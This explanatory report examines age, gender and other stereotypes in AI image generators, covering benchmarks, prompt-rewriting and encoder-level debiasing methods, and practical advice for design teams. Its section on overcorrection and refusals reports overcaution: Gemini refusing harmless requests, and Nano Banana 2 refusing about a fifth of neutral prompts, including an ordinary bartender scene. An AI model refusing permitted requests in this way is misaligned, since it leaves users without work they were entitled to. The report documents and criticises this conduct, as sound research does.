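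Only 37 of the benchmark's 1,831 scenes concern age. In 57% of attempts at these scenes, both the stereotype prompt and its opposite succeeded, so prompts that contradicted an age stereotype worked at least 57% of the time. That 57% was the highest rate for any of the eleven kinds of stereotype. Two of the three automatic measures found almost no lean in the neutral age scenes, while the third found a strong one, so the benchmark is of little use for judging how strong the age default is.

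Midjourney did much better with ordinary activities such as housework, where 99% of the figures that Linares-Lanzman and colleagues kept for "an older person" looked 65 or over. An age word is probably enough to get an older person mopping a floor, but a designer should expect some failures when asking for one wearing a virtual-reality headset.

The rest of the scene also affects who appears. In a language-model check of 300 of the candidate scenes, only 37% of the neutral prompts gave no hint of either side. Dai and colleagues also generated images of the same subjects without a scene, using prompts such as "a photo of a mover". The results didn't predict who would appear in the full scene, so a team can't find out who will appear in its kitchen scene by testing "a photo of a smartwatch user".

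### Rewriting the prompt to remove stereotypes

Users may not know which stereotypes a prompt will bring up, so several researchers have had a language model rewrite the prompt for them. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* for 100 prompts about nationalities, occupations and adjectives, such as "photo of a rude person". They made 1,200 pictures with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core. GPT-4o scored the pictures against a list of stereotyped features, and a language model told to add diversity and realistic context then rewrote the prompts.

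With rewritten prompts, the stereotype score fell by 61% for nationalities, 69% for occupations and 51% for adjectives. The same list guided both the rewriting and the scoring, so the drop may be smaller on another measure. None of the three categories concerned age.

The rewritten prompts also tended to produce generic pictures that matched the original request less closely. Barve and colleagues then interviewed 17 people, asking what they expected to see for several prompts before showing them the pictures. The participants valued inclusive pictures but often found the stereotyped ones more recognizable and closer to what they had imagined. They learned only at the end that the pictures were generated, so distrust of AI can't explain the preference.

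A design team that generates four pictures and picks the one that "looks right" may choose the stereotype even from a varied set, if a cardigan and a rocking chair make an older user easy to recognize.

Rewriting also works much better when the rewriter knows what to correct. Dai and colleagues tested this by scoring each picture from 0 to 100, with zero for any that didn't match the original prompt and more points for less stereotyping among those that did.

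| What the rewriting model knew | Combined score | Pictures that matched the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 27.4 | 87.5% |
| Nothing about the stereotype | 26.6 | 76.4% |
| The closest stereotype in the collection | 30.3 | 77.1% |
| The stereotype behind this prompt | 36.0 | 80.4% |

When the rewriting model was given the relevant stereotype, it added "regardless of gender" to the prompt about a mover. Without the stereotype, it changed the mover to "a professional mover" in work clothes, which did not address gender. An automatic search found the right stereotype for only 40% of the prompts.

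Even the best result is uncertain. Another vision-language model, which had played no part in building the benchmark, scored a sample of 297 scenes. Its scores also showed less stereotyping after informed rewriting, but no significant gain in the combined score. A designer who already knows the likely fault can address it more directly by asking for "a woman of about 75" than by asking for a picture without stereotypes.

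### Changing the prompt after encoding

Some methods keep the user's words but alter the numbers that the text encoder makes from them. In a simple version, Dai and colleagues encoded the stereotype prompt and its opposite, subtracted the first from the second, and added twice the difference to the encoded neutral prompt. The combined score rose to 36.9, but only 67.5% of the pictures still matched the original prompt. This method also requires knowing the stereotype in advance.

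Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, describe a method that removes information about a whole attribute, such as age or gender, from every prompt. It has three steps:

1. The researchers encode a set of example prompts that name different groups, such as "a lady playing computer", and work out how the encoded prompts differ between groups.
2. They calculate a projection, a way of compressing the encoded prompt that drops those differences and keeps as much of the remaining meaning as possible.
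3. They add a random push toward one of the groups, so that different pictures show different people.

The projection P minimizes

−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

where Σ records how the encoded example prompts vary and B holds the average encoding of each group. The first term rewards a projection for keeping variation, and the second penalizes it for keeping differences between groups. A larger λ removes more information about the group, at the risk of removing other meaning with it. Without the random push, the method can produce people with few features of any group. In the researchers' example, a firefighter lost his beard.

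The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3, using 100 job titles and twelve pictures of each. They sorted the people shown into three age groups: about 18 to 30, 31 to 55, and 56 or over. The fairness score is 1 when the three groups are equally common and 0 when everyone belongs to one group. It rose from 0.165 to 0.412, and to 0.45 in versions with other text encoders. To make the groups equally common, about 56 of every 100 pictures would have had to show someone from a different age group before the change, and about 39 after it (a measure called total variation distance). The score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.783 to 0.742.

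One comparison casts doubt on these age figures. The researchers also tested prompts that named each group in turn, which they expected to give the best result any method could achieve. This raised the gender score from 0.167 to 0.732 but the age score only from 0.165 to 0.21, and they don't explain the difference. Either Stable Diffusion 3 mostly failed to depict the requested ages or the face classifier failed to recognize them. If the classifier was at fault, the improvement to 0.412 is unreliable too. Adding a sentence that asked the generator to avoid bias gave a similar age score of 0.202.

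A user of a commercial generator can't apply either method, because both need access to the encoded prompt. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes an alternative that changes only the prompt's text and therefore works with any generator. The software searches about 1,200 short statements about stereotypes, their opposites and cultural practices. It finds the five closest to the user's prompt, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt.

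GPT-4o then scores its own rewrite of the prompt for bias and inclusiveness, while a separate measure compares the new prompt's meaning with the original's. If either score is too low, the software tries again, up to five times. It keeps any age or gender that the user named. No step examines a picture, so the software can't detect when the image generator ignores the new wording.

The researchers tested 100 prompts about occupations on eight generators. They measured variety by the effective number of age groups, which is 1 when everyone falls into one group and 9 when all nine groups are equally common. The table leaves out GPT-5-image because its published figures are identical to those for GPT Image 1, which suggests a copying error.

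| Generator | Effective number of age groups, original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.60 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.24 | 3.05 |
| Zimage | 2.83 | 4.04 |
| GPT Image 1 | 3.25 | 4.41 |
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 3.44 | 2.78 |
| Stable Diffusion Lightning | 3.64 | 4.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.97 | 3.94 |

Age variety increased in five generators, hardly changed in Gemini 3 Pro and fell in Qwen-VL-2512. More variety isn't necessarily better, because three of the nine age groups cover people under 20, and a generator could reach the maximum of 9 only if a third of its surgeons and judges were children or teenagers. The measure also doesn't show whether the added people were older or younger. The researchers didn't test GPT-4o without the collection of statements, so it's unclear how much the collection contributed.

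### Are newer generators fairer?

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested whether newer versions of an image generator misrepresent gender less. They compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, using prompts for 20 occupations, each worded in five ways. They made 2,000 pictures with each model.

| Model, oldest to newest | Pictures showing men | Variation in the share of men between wordings, in points |
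|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 9.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 12.0 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 12.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 13.3 |

The share of men rose before falling in the newest model, which was also the most sensitive to wording. The improvement came largely from jobs that women have historically held, where the share of men fell from 65.5% with SDXL to 45.2%. But among pilots, the share of men rose from 80–88% in the earlier models to 98% in the newest.

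Gupta and Brown ran all four models with the same settings, including a guidance scale of 7.5. Plitsis and colleagues used a lower value for SDXL, so the peak Gupta and Brown found for that model may partly reflect strong guidance. An extra test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on the five most stereotyped occupations produced 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for the open models, but it used only 100 pictures and one prompt wording.

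The benchmark by Dai and colleagues includes newer commercial generators. They used four models to generate images from the neutral prompts and had a vision-language model rate each image from 0 (no stereotype) to 5.

| Generator | Pictures that matched the prompt | Average stereotype rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 77.9% | 3.22 |
| Qwen-Image | 87.5% | 3.39 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 98.2% | 3.16 |
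| GPT Image 2 | 99.6% | 3.49 |

GPT Image 2 matched the neutral prompts almost perfectly and had the highest stereotype rating. Both are possible because a picture of a young man using a smartwatch matches the prompt "a person using a smartwatch". GPT Image 2's greater accuracy may even explain part of the difference in ratings, because the averages include pictures that didn't match the prompt, and those pictures are less likely to show the stereotype that goes with the requested scene.

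The ratings are also close together, and the researchers chose the scenes based on Qwen-Image's defaults. They did not test whether GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2 follows requests that contradict a stereotype. A generator that draws almost everything in the prompt may well do better at this than Qwen-Image, and a designer could then correct the picture just by naming the attribute.

Gupta and Brown didn't measure age. Tang and colleagues tested mostly newer generators in 2026 and found that they still drew few older people in emergencies, so there is little sign that the default to younger people is disappearing without deliberate correction.

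### Overcorrection and refusals

A correction that applies to every prompt will sometimes be wrong. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew people of several ethnicities when asked for German soldiers of the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for several months. It said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range made no sense. It also said the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

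Fu and colleagues cite this episode as a reason to test prompts whose subjects have a fixed gender, such as "the Pope" and "the King of France". Naming men and women in turn in the prompts added some women to these pictures. FairImagen left the figures mostly male because the encoded prompts still carried enough information about gender to produce men.

Product scenes can go wrong in the same way. Showing three age groups equally often would be a poor rule for an app that helps students find their first apartment. A team that relies on a built-in correction therefore still has to compare the images with the users it expects.

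A generator can also avoid a stereotyped picture by producing none. Nano Banana 2, a Google model from 2026, returned no picture for 21.2% of the neutral requests in the benchmark by Dai and colleagues. The rate was 44.0% for prompts about race, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for professions. One refused prompt described a bartender who had just taken a customer's order. GPT Image 2 refused 18 of the 5,493 requests, or 0.3%.

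Some of the refused prompts were hard to picture, such as one about how a nationality's "social and cultural outlook" is described. Prompts for ordinary usage scenes would probably be refused less often. The researchers don't give a refusal rate for age.

Refusals also distort comparisons. Nano Banana 2 had the lowest stereotype rating of the four, but that rating covers only the pictures it returned, and the refused prompts might have raised or lowered it. Refusals can also mislead a design team if the generator refuses "an older Black woman taking medication" and the team uses whatever pictures it can get instead. Dai and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate beside any bias score, and a team could note which users it couldn't get a picture of.

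### How many pictures does a team need to check?

A team can check a generator before relying on it by making a set of pictures from one prompt and counting who appears. Suppose that 5% of the people it draws for a prompt look old. The chance that 20 pictures include none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the team needs the smallest n for which

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

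which is 59. The table gives the same calculation for other shares.

| Share of pictures that show an older person | Chance that 5 pictures show none | Chance that 20 pictures show none | Pictures needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 29 |
| 22% | 29% | 0.7% | 13 |

If 59 pictures include no older person, the true share is probably below 5%, though variations on one picture count as only one of the 59. Generating that many is reasonable for testing a generator that a company will use for years, but wasteful for finding an older user for one storyboard. At a share of 5%, getting ten older figures would take about 200 pictures on average, so naming the age in the prompt would be much quicker.

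DiffusionWorldViewer (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) is a tool for Stable Diffusion that generates pictures from a user's prompt, classifies the people in them and shows bar charts of their gender, race and age. The user can then ask for equal shares of each group, the US population's mix or a custom mix, or move a slider from the model's default toward equal shares.

For each picture, the software picks a gender, race and age at random, according to the chosen proportions, and steers the image model toward them. This changes the person while keeping much of the original composition. Unlike prompt rewriting, it would let a team compare an older and a younger user in nearly the same kitchen.

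But the charts summarize only five pictures. If a generator shows an older person in 5% of its pictures, the chart will include none 77% of the time, and a single older person will count as 20%. The presets can also be unsuitable. The youngest of the tool's nine age groups is 0 to 2 years, so with equal shares, about one in nine pictures of a smartwatch user would show a baby or toddler, and a design team would have to set its own mix.

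De Simone and colleagues watched 18 people use the tool, including designers, artists and programmers from ten countries. Eleven participants from non-Western settings found that the original pictures didn't fit their part of the world. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether seeing the charts changes which pictures people choose.

### Teaching people what to look for

Counting ages will not reveal a stereotyped posture or a device that can't work. Mack and colleagues tested two ways to help people notice such faults in pictures of disabled people. One was a one-page guide, with examples, to four kinds of fault:

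- The picture invites pity.
- It makes the person look superhuman or extreme.
- It centers on medicine or death.
- It gets assistive equipment wrong.

The other was automatic feedback from GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, which checked each picture for the same four faults.

The 103 participants imagined that they were preparing a presentation about people with disabilities. Each rated how likely they would be to use ten pictures made with DALL-E 3, two of which had none of the faults. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to the guide, the automatic feedback, both or neither, and everyone rated the pictures again. The guide significantly reduced participants' willingness to use stereotyped pictures. The researchers report no such effect for the feedback alone, though a newer model might give better advice.

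The ratings measure what people said they would do, just after they had read about the faults, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In a separate study with ten interviewees, people who had recognized a stereotype often struggled to write a prompt that removed it. A team that can spot stereotypes but can't correct them needs another source of pictures.

A similar page about older users would be easy to write. Designers could use it to check whether the person is operating the product, whether the room and clothes are more dated than those of the product's likely buyers, and whether every older figure is alone. Nobody appears to have tested such a page with designers.

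### Alternatives to a generated person

A team can also rely less on the generator to decide what users look like. No study appears to have compared the following four approaches on the same project, so this comparison uses separate evidence for each.

| Approach | What decides the user's appearance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written from interviews | The interviews, for everything the prompt names | The generator still fills in the rest |
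| Review by people like those shown | Those people, through their corrections | The team needs time to find and pay them |
| Photographs | A real person and the photographer | The product must exist, at least as a mock-up |
| Drawings without detailed faces | Nobody, unless a caption names an age | People find the user less credible |

Interviews give the designer a person's age, home and routine, so the prompt can describe a real kitchen and where the tablets are kept. But the Istanbul personas showed that transcripts alone don't establish what a person looks like. The designer also has to put visible details such as skin tone, build and clothing in the prompt, then check that the generator drew them.

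Reviewers who share the users' experience can catch faults that a design team would miss, such as unreadable braille. But a review can come too late if the team has already settled its requirements, and one reviewer can't represent everyone over 65. A team that plans to test its product with older people can show them the first storyboard when it recruits them.

Photographs avoid many inaccuracies, because a real person can only hold a real device in a physically possible way. They can still be stereotyped, as AARP's count of pictures from 2018 showed, but the choice has improved since, and the Centre for Ageing Better offers a free library of photographs of older people. For a product that doesn't exist yet, a team can photograph someone using a cardboard model. That person can also find out whether the button is within reach, which a generated picture can't establish. Photographs need consent,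 and they take longer than generated pictures to redo when the design changes.

Drawings without detailed faces suit the early stages of design, when the team hasn't decided who the product is for, and they may invite less stereotyping than realistic pictures. But viewers then have to imagine the user themselves, and a young team may imagine someone young. A caption such as "Rosa, 78, lives alone" prevents this.

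Generators can still supply the background, as they did for some of the students Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed. For the medication reminder, the team could generate a kitchen with a sink, a stove and a high cupboard, then draw Rosa where she would stand when the alarm sounds.
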